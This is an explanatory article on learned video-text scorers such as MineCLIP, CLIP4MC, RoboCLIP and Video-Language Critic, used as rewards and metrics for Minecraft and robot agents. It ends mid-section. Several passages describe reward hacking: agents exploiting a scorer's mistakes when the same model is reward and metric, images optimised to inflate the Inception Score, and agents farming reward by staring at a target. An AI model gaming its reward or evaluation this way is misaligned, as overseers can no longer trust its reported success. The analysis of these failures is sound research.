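# Learned video-text reward models as automatic metrics for open-ended agent tasks

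## Why open-ended agent tasks need a learned metric

A learned video-text reward model is a neural network that takes a written task and a video of an attempt at it, and returns a number for how well the two match. Researchers use these models on agents, which are programs that act step by step towards a goal in a game, a simulator or a robot body. The number can be used to train the agent, to report how well it did, or both. Researchers need them for tasks like "build a house" or "tidy the table", where a person can usually tell at a glance whether the agent has succeeded but an ordinary program can't.

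An *open-ended task* is a task that can be described in words, but whose success no program can check from the state of the environment. An *episode* is one attempt by an agent, recorded as video (also called a "trajectory" or "rollout"). A *scorer* is any learned model that takes the task description and the video and returns a number or a verdict.

### What code can check and what it cannot

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a procedurally generated 3D world, gather materials, craft tools and build whatever they like. It has no score to maximise and no fixed storyline, so researchers can set almost any goal in it, which makes it a good place to test agents on open-ended tasks. Players have also posted many videos of the game, which can be used to train a learned metric. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 million active players and a collection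 of more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, totalling 33 years of play and 2.2 billion words of transcript.

The MineDojo benchmark has two kinds of task. The 1,581 *programmatic* tasks cover survival, gathering, tool-making and combat, and each has a success function, which is code that maps the current state of the game world to 0 or 1. For "obtain 1 diamond", the function only has to check the agent's inventory. The 1,560 *creative* tasks have no such function. Of these, 216 are handwritten, including "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". Another 1,042 come from YouTube tutorials, and the remaining 302 come from GPT-3, a language model.

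Nothing in the list of blocks marks a building as haunted, so a hand-written success function for the haunted house would have to check for simpler features. It could easily find a zombie in the game state and, with some effort, four walls and a roof around it. But these checks would accept a dirt box with a zombie in it and reject a ruined mansion with a hole in the roof.

Whether a task counts as programmatic or creative depends partly on how much computation is needed to check success. Fan and colleagues classify "find an ocean" as creative, even though people can easily recognize an ocean, because the simulator has no exact record of where the oceans are in a randomly generated world. A program could locate them by scanning the world chunk by chunk, but the researchers judged that this would take too much computation.

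Code can check fewer tasks outside simulators. A real kitchen, for example, has no inventory for code to read. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward models for robots, notes that the variables a coded check would need are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable in real scenes.

### Three ways to judge an episode

The obvious way to judge whether an agent has built a haunted house is to ask a person. Fan and colleagues call human scoring precise but more expensive than automatic scoring. They recommend 100 episodes per task, so running one agent through all 1,560 creative tasks produces 156,000 episodes. If each episode takes a minute to watch, which is a guess and probably low for house-building, scoring that agent takes 2,600 hours, and the next agent takes as long again. By comparison, BASALT, an earlier Minecraft contest that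 relied on human judges, had four tasks.

The precision of human labels also depends on who gives them and under what instructions. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to tell computer-generated images from real ones. The workers got 78.7% right, while the researchers themselves got over 95%. Results changed drastically once workers received feedback on their mistakes. Even with this variation, a human label is the best reference available for a haunted house.

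A hand-written proxy is code that measures something close to the task. For "milk a cow", Fan and colleagues wrote this one, where $d_{\min,t}$ is the shortest distance to the cow that the agent has reached by step $t$:

$$r_t = 10\,\max(d_{\min,t-1} - d_{\min,t},\ 0) + 200 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{milk collected})$$

The agent earns a small reward each time it gets closer to the cow than before, and a large one for the milk. The distance comes from a simulated sensor that reports the true type of whatever the agent is facing, which the benchmark hides from agents. The reward for hunting a cow took more work to design because the cow runs away. The team added points for each hit and reset the distance record after every hit. Such code needs almost no compute to run, but writing it takes a fair amount of thought that does not carry over to the next task. MineDojo offers rewards of this kind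 for only a small subset of its programmatic tasks and for none of its creative tasks.

A learned scorer is trained once, and after that each new task needs only a one-sentence description. MineCLIP, the scorer that Fan and colleagues trained on their YouTube collection, has 150 million parameters, so querying it takes much more computation than running a few lines of code, though it surely costs far less than paying a person. The user gives up certainty, because nobody knows how often the scorer is right until someone compares its scores with human labels. Human raters are therefore still needed, but only to judge a sample.

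### From image generators to captions

Image generation researchers had faced the same problem earlier, since no program can check whether a generated picture looks like a photograph. Fan and colleagues say their metric was inspired by two from that field, the Inception Score and the FID.

The Inception Score comes from Salimans and colleagues. They ran every generated image through Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and looked for two things. For a single image $x$, the network's probabilities over categories, $p(y|x)$, should pile up on a few labels, which suggests that the picture contains a recognisable object. Averaged over all images, the probabilities $p(y)$ should spread out, which suggests variety. The score combines the two by measuring how far each image's distribution lies from the average one:

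$$\text{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Images with high Inception Scores were also somewhat harder for people to tell from real ones. Workers' accuracy at this task fell from 78.7% to 71.4% when only the top 1% of generated images by score were kept.

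Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, objected that the Inception Score makes no use of real images. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, takes the activations of an inner layer of the same network, computes their mean $m$ and covariance $C$ for the generated images and the same quantities $m_w$ and $C_w$ for real ones, and measures the gap:

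$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. In tests on images damaged with blur, noise or black rectangles, the FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Within a year, *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gave examples where the FID disagreed with human judgement.

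Both metrics grade a whole collection of images, and neither takes any text. A benchmark for agents has to score one episode against one sentence. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) is closer to this, since it uses OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well a caption fits an image.

CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, such that inputs with similar content get similar lists. In the version that Hessel and colleagues used, each embedding has 512 numbers. *Cosine similarity* compares two embeddings by the angle between them when they are treated as vectors. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

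Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for "house" and one for "zombie", although the numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear labels. The haunted-house task is (1, 1). An episode that ends with a zombie in a house is also (1, 1), so its cosine similarity to the task is 1. An episode that ends with a house and no zombie is (1, 0), and its similarity is 0.71, which is fairly high for a failed attempt.

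CLIP is a *contrastive model*. Its training raises the cosine similarity of images and captions that belong together and lowers it for mismatched pairs, over 400 million pairs from the web. Hessel and colleagues left the trained model as it was and defined

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\ 0)$$

for a caption embedding $c$ and an image embedding $v$. The factor 2.5 is there because the cosines they observed ran from about 0 to about 0.4, and multiplying stretches that range to fill 0 to 1. A CLIPScore of 0.75 is therefore not a 75% chance that the caption is right. It is a raw cosine of 0.3.

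On one set of caption ratings, CLIPScore still agreed with experts better than earlier metrics did. Its rank correlation with the experts was 51.2, where 100 would be perfect agreement, compared with 50.1 for the best earlier metric and 44.9 for the widely used SPICE. Unlike CLIPScore, both of those metrics need reference captions written by people. When given a correct caption and a copy with one wrong noun (such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle"), CLIPScore ranked the correct one higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was weaker on news captions, where the right words depend on context that the picture does not show. The metric remains in use, for example in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which includes it among its measures for machine-written descriptions of traffic scenes.

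MineCLIP applies the same kind of comparison to a run of 16 video frames and a task description. The newer alternative is a *generative vision-language model*, which takes images or video together with a prompt and responds in text. One can show it the episode and ask whether there is a zombie in the house. The robot work that Zhang and colleagues survey includes both approaches. Some methods use a CLIP-style similarity as the reward, while another asks a generative model about task completion and uses the probability of the answer "true".

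### One model as both reward and metric

A score is a *reward* when a training algorithm adjusts the agent to get more of it, and a *metric* when researchers report it as a result. These uses require different qualities. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward may improve an agent without accurately reflecting its progress, and that an accurate estimator of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

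If an agent learns to build haunted houses with MineCLIP as its reward and human raters judge the houses, a poor reward will show up as poor houses. Fan and colleagues had a similar safeguard on the eight programmatic tasks on which they trained agents, because they measured success from the game state. Their agents learned from MineCLIP plus a bonus for true success. On "hunt a cow", these agents succeeded 83.5% of the time, against 48.3% for agents that learned from the hand-written reward. The same check showed that the learned reward worked badly on "shear a sheep", where the rates were 12.1% and 52.3%.

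If the agent learned by copying human players and MineCLIP is used only to grade it, MineCLIP will still make mistakes, but the agent has had no chance to learn where they are.

Using MineCLIP as both the training reward and the evaluation metric removes that protection. If dark buildings with something green in the window happen to score high, training pushes the agent towards them, and the metric then counts them as successes. The reported success rate rises whether the agent gets better at the task or at exploiting the scorer's mistakes, and readers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

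Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP as both the only reward and the success metric for four creative tasks. On "dig a hole", their agents scored 91.6%, while agents trained with the original CLIP scored 0.0%. The gap probably reflects a real difference, since the CLIP-trained agents also scored 0.0% on all eight programmatic tasks, where the game state determines success. It is harder to say how far to trust the 91.6% itself. Training with the same model that measures success also doesn't always produce the highest score. MineCLIP came in two variants, one of which was used to measure success. On "find a nether portal", agents trained with the other variant scored 89.8%, while agents trained with the one used as the metric scored 37.4%, though that figure varied wildly between training runs.

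Salimans and colleagues anticipated this problem in image generation. They advised using the Inception Score only as a rough guide, and only for models "trained via some independent criterion". In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) instead optimized images to raise the score. They took images from an existing generator and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the Inception network's confidence in one chosen category, cycling through all 1,000 categories. The resulting images looked no more natural than before, but they scored 900.15 out of a possible 1,000, when the best published generators scored around 10.

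Barratt and Sharma add that a metric can be exploited without training on it. Choosing between models by their score, or using the score to decide when to stop training, also favors models that exploit the metric, though less strongly. Heusel and colleagues themselves stopped training their image generators when the FID or a similar measure no longer fell, and then reported the FID.

An agent in Minecraft can change what appears on the screen only by acting in the game, so it cannot fool the scorer by editing pixels directly. It is unclear how many other ways of fooling the scorer remain. Good agreement with human raters on ordinary episodes does not show that the scorer is reliable on episodes from agents trained against it.

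## Training a scorer on internet video and captions

Many of a scorer's mistakes come from the videos and text in its training data. MineCLIP is a useful example because Fan and colleagues documented almost every step. They trained CLIP further on short Minecraft clips, which they paired with what the player was saying at the time instead of labelling them by hand.

### From YouTube videos to training pairs

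The team searched YouTube for channels using phrases such as "Minecraft Guide", listed every video on those channels, and kept the ones the uploader had filed under Minecraft. They favoured videos with English transcripts, including those YouTube had produced by speech recognition or machine translation. They dropped videos that had fewer than 100 views, were under a minute long, were age-restricted, or had a title or description that set off a toxicity filter. That left about 730,000 videos.

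MineCLIP used at most about 1% of the 33 years of footage collected. The team made a list of the game's creatures, blocks and items and searched the transcripts for those words. Around each match they kept a stretch of 16 to 77 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77.) They then picked a random moment within the matched speech and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around it. This gave them 640,000 pairs of clip and text, with at most about 2,800 hours of video.

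Suppose a player says "I'll need a zombie for this house, so let's wait until it gets dark". The sentence is selected because it contains the word "zombie", but the clip shows a field at sunset. MineCLIP's training still treats the two as a correct pair.

### Turning a clip into numbers

MineCLIP takes 16 frames from each clip, at 160 by 256 pixels. CLIP's image encoder embeds each frame, and a *temporal aggregator* combines the 16 embeddings into one for the whole clip. MineCLIP then computes the score by comparing the clip's embedding with the transcript's embedding from CLIP's text encoder.

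The team updated only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder, presumably to keep a much smaller and noisier dataset from damaging what CLIP had already learned. They added a new aggregator, followed by a new, small adapter network that initially passed its input through almost unchanged. Training took two passes through the data on eight GPUs.

Fan and colleagues built two versions of the aggregator. One uses *average pooling*, which averages the 16 frame embeddings. This is fast but ignores the order of the frames, so a clip of a player building a wall gets the same embedding as that clip played in reverse. The other uses *attention*, passing the frame embeddings through two transformer layers that can take order into account. It is slower, but the team found it gave a better reward in general. Agents trained with the attention version milked a cow in 64.5% of attempts, against 6.5% for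 average pooling. Average pooling did better on fighting a zombie, at 72.3% to 47.3%.

MineCLIP scores an agent on its 16 most recent frames, which may cover much less time than the training clips did. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) counts 0.05 seconds per frame, following the specification of MineRL, the software on which MineDojo builds. At that rate 16 frames last 0.8 seconds, so the agent would seem to move ten to twenty times more slowly than the players in the training clips. It is unclear how much this hurts the scores. In any case, 16 frames cover far too little time to show a house being built.

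The image encoder processes each frame separately, so two neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 frame embeddings, and the software can store these instead of recomputing them. It also needs to embed the task description only once. Both savings matter when an agent trains for millions of steps.

### The InfoNCE loss by hand

Training needs a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly and that each training step tries to reduce. MineCLIP uses one called InfoNCE. The model processes pairs in batches, and for each clip in a batch the loss asks how well the model can pick out that clip's own text from all the texts in the batch. If $s_1$ is the clip's similarity to its own text and $s_2, \dots, s_N$ are its similarities to the others, then

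$$p = \frac{\exp(s_1/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_j/\lambda)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct text, and $\lambda$ is the *temperature*, which controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect $p$.

Take a batch of three, a clip of a player shearing a sheep, and a temperature of 0.05:

| Text | Similarity | Divided by 0.05 | Exponential | Share of total |
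|---|---|---|---|---|
| "now we shear the sheep" (match) | 0.30 | 6 | 403.4 | 0.67 |
| "grab some milk from the cow" | 0.25 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.24 |
| "keep digging for diamonds" | 0.20 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.09 |

The match probability is about 0.67, and the loss, its negative natural logarithm, is about 0.41. If training raises the similarity of the match to 0.40 and leaves the others alone, the probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. With a temperature of 1, the original similarities would give a probability of only 0.35, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing among three. The full loss also measures how well the model picks the right clip for each text.

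Adding 0.5 to all three similarities would not change the loss, which depends only on the differences between them, so this training doesn't set a score that means "done". Malato and colleagues used raw MineCLIP scores to compare five agents on "find ocean", and the averages ran from 19.82 to 20.47, with standard deviations of around 1. The second-highest score went to an agent that had failed all four tasks that code could check. The five agents may have been equally good at finding oceans, but we can't tell from the raw scores.

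### What narration teaches

Narrated video covers a very large vocabulary and costs almost nothing to collect. A scorer can learn from it what a nether portal looks like, or how a player moves when fighting a spider. But InfoNCE only trains the model to detect whatever separates a clip's own text from the other texts in the batch. In the example above, detecting the sheep is enough, and also detecting whether the wool came off would not lower the loss further.

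The keyword search makes this worse because it ensures that every text names a thing, but not that it describes an action or a result. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with captioned robot videos, where a model could solve part of the matching task by connecting objects in the caption to objects in the scene, without considering whether the robot had succeeded.

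Players also probably name objects far more often than they say a task is finished, and they probably rarely say that an attempt has failed, since edited tutorials tend to leave failed attempts out. This is an inference from how people narrate, and none of these papers counts such remarks. If it is right, MineCLIP's training data included very few clips that show a house with no zombie in it while the narrator says the haunted house isn't finished yet.

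Often the speech does not match the picture at all. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, call the alignment of text and video in the MineDojo collection "totally a catastrophe". Even after they cleaned the data and retrained MineCLIP on it, the model ranked the right transcript first for only 12.4% of clips in a test on 4,096 held-out pairs. That is still far better than the 0.02% expected from guessing.

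### Using CLIP without further training

The easiest alternative is to skip the training. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot by using publicly available CLIP models, without further tuning, to compare each frame with a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A human rater then watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every episode at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, and never at standing on one leg or crossing its arms.

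All eight tasks are poses that a single frame can show. Five worked every time, but four of those needed the largest public CLIP model. The look of the simulation also mattered. In a simple game where a car has to climb a hill, training failed with the plain default graphics but succeeded with realistic textures on the hill and car.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP-type models in a simulated house, where the agent had to find, lift and place objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where it had to open apps. The scorer compared each frame with the current goal and a set of other goals, and gave a reward when the current goal stood out clearly enough. Accuracy rose with model size, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The template "Screenshot of [app] on Android" also worked better than "Open [app]", probably because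 CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and rarely give orders. Task prompts for a contrastive scorer should therefore describe what success looks like.

Plain CLIP needs no training data, but it can only score what is visible in one frame, and only in footage that resembles pictures on the web. Minecraft's blocky animals apparently don't resemble web pictures, and Fan and colleagues suspect that this is why plain CLIP failed as a reward on all eight of their programmatic tasks.

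### CLIP4MC

CLIP4MC, a model by Jiang and colleagues, keeps MineCLIP's architecture but uses different training data and a different training objective.

They first transcribed the audio again with Whisper, a speech recognition model, and added punctuation with another model so that each text consisted of whole sentences. After a keyword search like MineDojo's, they cut 16-second clips, split each clip into three segments where the content changed, and kept the segment that MineCLIP scored as closest to the text. They kept the better half of the resulting 1.28 million pairs. They made two versions of the final dataset, one that ranks pairs by MineCLIP's similarity score and one that ranks them mainly by how large the named object appears on screen, which they estimated by comparing MineCLIP's embeddings for small patches of the frame with the object's name. Both methods use MineCLIP to clean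 the data for its successor, so a systematic error in MineCLIP could easily pass into the new dataset.

The new objective tries to make the score rise as the agent makes progress. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that MineCLIP gives similarly high scores whenever the target is in view, and they assumed that an agent which is further along will usually be closer to its target, so the target will look bigger. During training they therefore sometimes swap a correct clip with a wrong one from the same batch. If the target fills a share $a$ of the frame, the probability of a swap is

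$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{a}{0.02},\ 0\right)$$

No swap happens when the cow fills 2% of the frame or more. The chance of a swap is 25% when the cow fills 1%, and it approaches 50% as the cow shrinks to nothing. Over many batches, this lowers the scores of clips with distant cows. The team first tried a gentler method, giving such pairs less weight in the loss, but it did not work because training still separated correct pairs from wrong ones, only with smaller weights.

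A version of MineCLIP retrained on the new data without swapping shows roughly what each change contributed. Agents hunting a pig succeeded 1.5% of the time with the official MineCLIP as part of their reward, 14.1% with the retrained version and 30.6% with CLIP4MC. The last two figures have standard errors of about 10 points, so the size of each improvement is uncertain. On milking a cow, agents succeeded about 84% of the time with all three models.

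CLIP4MC needs the same kind of narrated video as MineCLIP, plus an existing scorer to clean it. Its gains are on tasks whose target exists from the start. Jiang and colleagues expected no benefit from swapping on creative tasks like "dig a hole", because there is nothing to measure until the agent has dug the hole. A haunted house likewise can't be measured until the agent has built it.

### Comparing the episode with a demonstration

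Success is sometimes easier to show than to describe in writing, and *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) can score an agent against either a sentence or a demonstration video. It uses S3D, a network that other researchers had trained on HowTo100M, a collection of captioned clips of people doing everyday things, without training it further. RoboCLIP reduces an episode of 128 frames to 32 and embeds the whole sequence at once. The score is the dot product of this embedding and that of the sentence or demonstration, and the agent receives it only at the end of the episode.

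RoboCLIP could train agents on three tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using sentences such as "robot closing green drawer". In a simulated kitchen, S3D's text and video embeddings matched poorly, so RoboCLIP used a recording of a robot doing the task instead. One demonstration was enough, and adding more made the results worse, perhaps because the average of several successful videos' embeddings need not resemble the embedding of any successful video. Plain CLIP, given only the last frame and a sentence, provided no useful signal in the same set of tests.

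The text version of RoboCLIP appears weaker than the video version. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses the text version as a baseline on three Meta-World tasks and reports low performance. It also notes that RoboCLIP's own results were better with video than with text.

Similarity to a demonstration also differs from success. In one kitchen demonstration, the robot twirled its wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The trained agent copied the twirl and missed the handle, but still opened the cabinet by pushing the door near the hinge. An agent that opened the cabinet in some ordinary way might well score lower. The problem would be worse for "build a house", since two good houses can look completely different. RoboCLIP needs no training data beyond what went into S3D, and it can score a whole short episode if successful episodes all look much like the example.

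### Training on robot video with a ranking of moments

Alakuijala and colleagues made the largest change to what the model learns. Like MineCLIP, their Video-Language Critic starts from CLIP's encoders, but it takes 12 frames spread across the entire episode. Its aggregator takes the task's embedding along with the frames and outputs a score directly, instead of computing the cosine similarity between separate video and task embeddings. The team made this change because they found that a video embedding made without reference to the task lost too much information about whether the task was complete.

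The loss has two parts. The first is the same matching loss that MineCLIP uses. The second adds a penalty whenever the score falls during a successful video. If $S_t$ is the score for the video up to frame $t$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{t}\max(S_t - S_{t+1},\ 0)$$

Scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 over four frames give a penalty of 0.1, for the drop from 0.4 to 0.3. A steady rise gives a penalty of 0. The team multiplied the penalty by 33 before adding it to the matching loss.

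They also trained the model on failures, which narrated video rarely provides in usable form. For Meta-World, they recorded 2,000 successful episodes and made 1,600 failed ones by replacing most of the demonstrator's actions with random movements. The failed videos have no captions and serve only as extra wrong answers in the matching loss. Because they show the same objects as the successful videos, the model can't rule them out by detecting objects alone.

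Choosing between versions of the model was hard because the usual measures, such as test loss and accuracy at matching videos with captions, did not track how well a model judged progress. So the team built 19 test cases in another simulator. The videos in each case start from the same scene but show the robot reaching for different objects, and a model passes if it scores the video with the right object highest. Anyone who trains a scorer could copy this test with fairly little effort, and it is closer to what a scorer has to do than matching clips and captions drawn from unrelated videos.

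On tasks left out of training, the finished model picked the one successful Meta-World episode from a set of six in 80% of cases. RoboCLIP, after training on the same data, reached 46%, and guessing would give 17%. The failed attempts had randomly chosen target positions, though, so they were probably easier to reject than near misses.

How much the model helped agents learn depended a good deal on its training videos. The team trained one version on 698,000 episodes with written instructions from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many robotics labs. Agents that learned Meta-World tasks with this version's help reached an average success rate of 63%, compared with 58% for agents that received only the simulator's signal for completing the task. Agents that used the version trained on Meta-World videos reached 78%. All of these agents also received the simulator's completion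 signal, which an open-ended task does not have. The results therefore show that the scorer can speed up learning, but not whether it can judge success without that signal.

This design can score a full episode and give partial credit along the way, but it needs videos already known to show success, because the ranking penalty only makes sense for those. Robot labs have such recordings, but a Minecraft clip from YouTube may not show a success, and even a successful builder may spend ten minutes tearing down a misplaced wall.

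## Turning similarity into a reward and a verdict

MineCLIP and other contrastive scorers return a similarity for each moment of an episode, which someone then has to turn into a reward or a pass-or-fail verdict. Raw similarity is a poor substitute for either. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plotted CLIP's similarity for an expert robot pressing a button alongside the distance between the robot's gripper and its goal. The similarity reflected some parts of the task but often did not follow the robot's progress.

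Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in three vision-language scorers, whose outputs were so noisy on expert episodes that the team used such rewards only for an agent's early practice. Even there, the reward could help without measuring anything sensible. Agents that had practised on rewards for lines of Shakespeare later learned to pick up a cup about as well as agents that had practised on real instructions. (The Shakespeare agents did much worse once the team added a bonus for exploring.)

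### Comparing the task with other prompts

Fan and colleagues compare the video with several prompts at once. Alongside the task, they give MineCLIP some *negative prompts*, which describe other things the agent might be doing. For "shear a sheep", these might be "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". The softmax formula from the InfoNCE loss then turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. If $P$ is the task's probability and $N$ is the total number of prompts, the *DIRECT* reward is

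$$r = \max\left(P - \frac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

Guessing among $N$ prompts would give each a probability of $1/N$, so the reward is the amount by which $P$, the probability assigned to the task's prompt, exceeds $1/N$. With four prompts, a $P$ of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.65, and a $P$ of 0.25 or less gives zero. Fan and colleagues don't let the reward go negative because they consider probabilities below chance too uncertain to use.

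The subtraction made a large difference in training. When agents received $P$ as their reward instead of DIRECT, their success rate fell from 64.5% to 8.6% at milking a cow and from 83.5% to 0.0% at hunting one. One possible reason is that an agent rewarded with $P$ gets about 0.25 per step for standing around, and stops getting it when it finishes the task and the episode ends. The subtraction matters less for a metric, since taking the same amount off every score doesn't change their order. The cut-off at zero can still change the order of episode averages.

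A high $P$ means only that the video matches the task better than it matches the other prompts on the list. $P$ is not the probability that the agent succeeded, because the probabilities add up to 1 even when the agent is facing a blank wall, and one of the prompts always gets the highest probability.

### How negative prompts change the score

Suppose an agent was told to build a haunted house with a zombie inside, and the video shows a finished house with no zombie. The table below computes the probabilities for two sets of negative prompts, using invented similarities and a temperature of 0.05.

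| Prompt | Similarity | Probability with unrelated negatives | Probability with close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "build a haunted house with zombie inside" (task) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| "dig a hole" | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| "milk a cow" | 0.10 | 0.02 | – |
| "find an ocean" | 0.10 | 0.02 | – |
| "build a house" | 0.35 | – | 0.66 |
| "build a barn" | 0.25 | – | 0.09 |
| "fight a zombie" | 0.15 | – | 0.01 |

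Both columns use the same video, with the same similarity to the task. The DIRECT reward is 0.67 with unrelated negatives, which looks like a clear success, but 0 with close negatives, because "build a house" describes the video better than the task description does.

Good negative prompts therefore describe the most likely ways to fail. They help only if the scorer matches the empty house more closely to "build a house" than to the task prompt, and training on narrated video does little to teach it that difference. A negative prompt can also be too close to the task prompt. For example, "build a spooky house with a zombie in it" would get about the same similarity as the task prompt, so $P$ couldn't rise much above 0.5 even for a perfect house.

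The number of prompts matters too. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses MineCLIP with 31 negative prompts taken from MineDojo's programmatic tasks, so its baseline is 1/32, or about 0.03. A $P$ of 0.2 would give no reward with four prompts, but a reward of 0.17 with 32. A list that long probably includes some prompts similar to any given programmatic task, such as hunting a different animal, but is less likely to include one similar to building a haunted house.

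Baumli and colleagues drew their negative prompts at random from goals that agents could achieve in the same environment, then kept the list fixed throughout training. If the list had changed, the same frame could have earned a reward at one step and none at the next. A metric needs a fixed list for the same reason, and other researchers can't reproduce a score based on $P$ without knowing which negative prompts it used.

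### Comparing the present with an earlier moment

Fan and colleagues' second formula, *DELTA*, rewards the change in $P$ from one step to the next:

$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

They used DIRECT for tasks with animals and monsters, which keep moving, and DELTA for the four creative tasks, because under DIRECT an agent can keep earning reward by staring at a stationary target such as a nether portal. DELTA gives no reward for a view that stays the same. But it did badly on the animal tasks. Agents trained with it milked a cow in 7.6% of attempts and never successfully hunted one, perhaps because the reward turns negative whenever the animal wanders out of view.

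When the DELTA rewards for a whole episode are added up, everything in the middle cancels. For four steps,

$$(P_2 - P_1) + (P_3 - P_2) + (P_4 - P_3) = P_4 - P_1$$

The total depends only on the first and last moments.

Adeniji and colleagues tested a related formula, which they took from an earlier method called ZeST. It measures how far the scene has changed since the start of the episode, and whether the change is in the direction the task asks for:

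$$r_i = \big(F(s_i) - F(s_0)\big)\cdot\big(L(x) - L(x_0)\big)$$

Here $F$ is CLIP's image encoder, $s_0$ is the first frame and $s_i$ is the current one. $L$ is the text encoder, $x$ is the instruction and $x_0$ is a prompt for the opposite action, such as "open microwave" when the instruction is "close microwave". The reward at the first frame is always 0. Anything that affects the embeddings of both frames equally, such as the colour of the kitchen wall, cancels in the subtraction.

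This works best with a fixed camera. A Minecraft agent has a first-person view, so turning around changes the whole picture, and the difference from the first frame then reflects much more than progress. Some tasks also have no obvious opposite. For "build a haunted house", it would probably have to be a description of the empty building site.

Adeniji and colleagues used the ZeST formula only for comparison. Their main reward, LAMP, comes from R3M, a model that takes the first frame, the current frame and the instruction, and returns a score. R3M was trained to raise this score over the course of a video, so the comparison with the first frame is part of the model. Agents that practised with the R3M reward did consistently well when they later learned to pick up a cup, and those using the ZeST formula did reasonably well.

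### Comparing the goal with a neutral description

Rocamonde and colleagues use a second sentence to discount features of the image that have nothing to do with the task. For the kneeling robot, the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the *baseline* is "a humanoid robot". The difference between the two text embeddings should represent kneeling. Their *goal-baseline regularisation* moves the image's embedding towards the straight line that runs through both texts, and then measures how far it is from the goal:

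$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the image embedding and $\mathbf{g}$ the goal embedding, both scaled to length 1. The line $L$ passes through the goal and baseline embeddings, and $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on it nearest to $\mathbf{s}$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how far the image embedding moves toward $L$. At $\alpha = 0$ it doesn't move, and $R$ is the ordinary cosine similarity. At $\alpha = 1$ it moves onto the line, which removes every component that doesn't lie along the direction from baseline to goal.

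Suppose embeddings had three numbers, representing "robot", "kneeling" and "strange background". The baseline is (1, 0, 0) and the goal is (0.8, 0.6, 0). An image of a robot kneeling in front of a strange background has the embedding (0.64, 0.48, 0.6), and an image of a robot standing in front of a plain background has the embedding (1, 0, 0). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the goal, so this measure doesn't distinguish kneeling from standing. The kneeling robot scores 0.95 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.998 with $\alpha = 1$. The standing robot stays at 0.80 because its embedding is already on the line through the baseline and the goal.

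In practice the benefit was modest. In the game where a car climbs a hill, the regularised reward followed the slope more closely, provided that the hill had realistic textures. For the kneeling robot, it agreed better with human labels of single frames, and small CLIP models benefited more than large ones. But the robot had already learned to kneel with the largest model without regularisation. On the three poses the robot had not mastered, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made no clear difference and higher values made the results worse. The team treats $\alpha$ as a setting to tune because two short sentences may not capture everything that matters about a pose.

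### One episode, three scores

All of these formulas give a number for each moment, but a metric needs one number for the whole episode. One option is to average them. For *STEVE-1*, a Minecraft agent that follows short instructions, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) used the best moment instead. They wanted to know how far the agent had completed a task "at all" during an episode. They embedded each stretch of 16 frames with MineCLIP and recorded the smallest cosine distance to the goal, which could be a sentence or a video clip. Cosine distance is usually defined as 1 minus cosine similarity, so the smallest distance is the highest similarity.

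Their version uses raw distances and no negative prompts, but one can take the best moment of $P$ in the same way. The table shows four invented episodes, each with four moments and four prompts.

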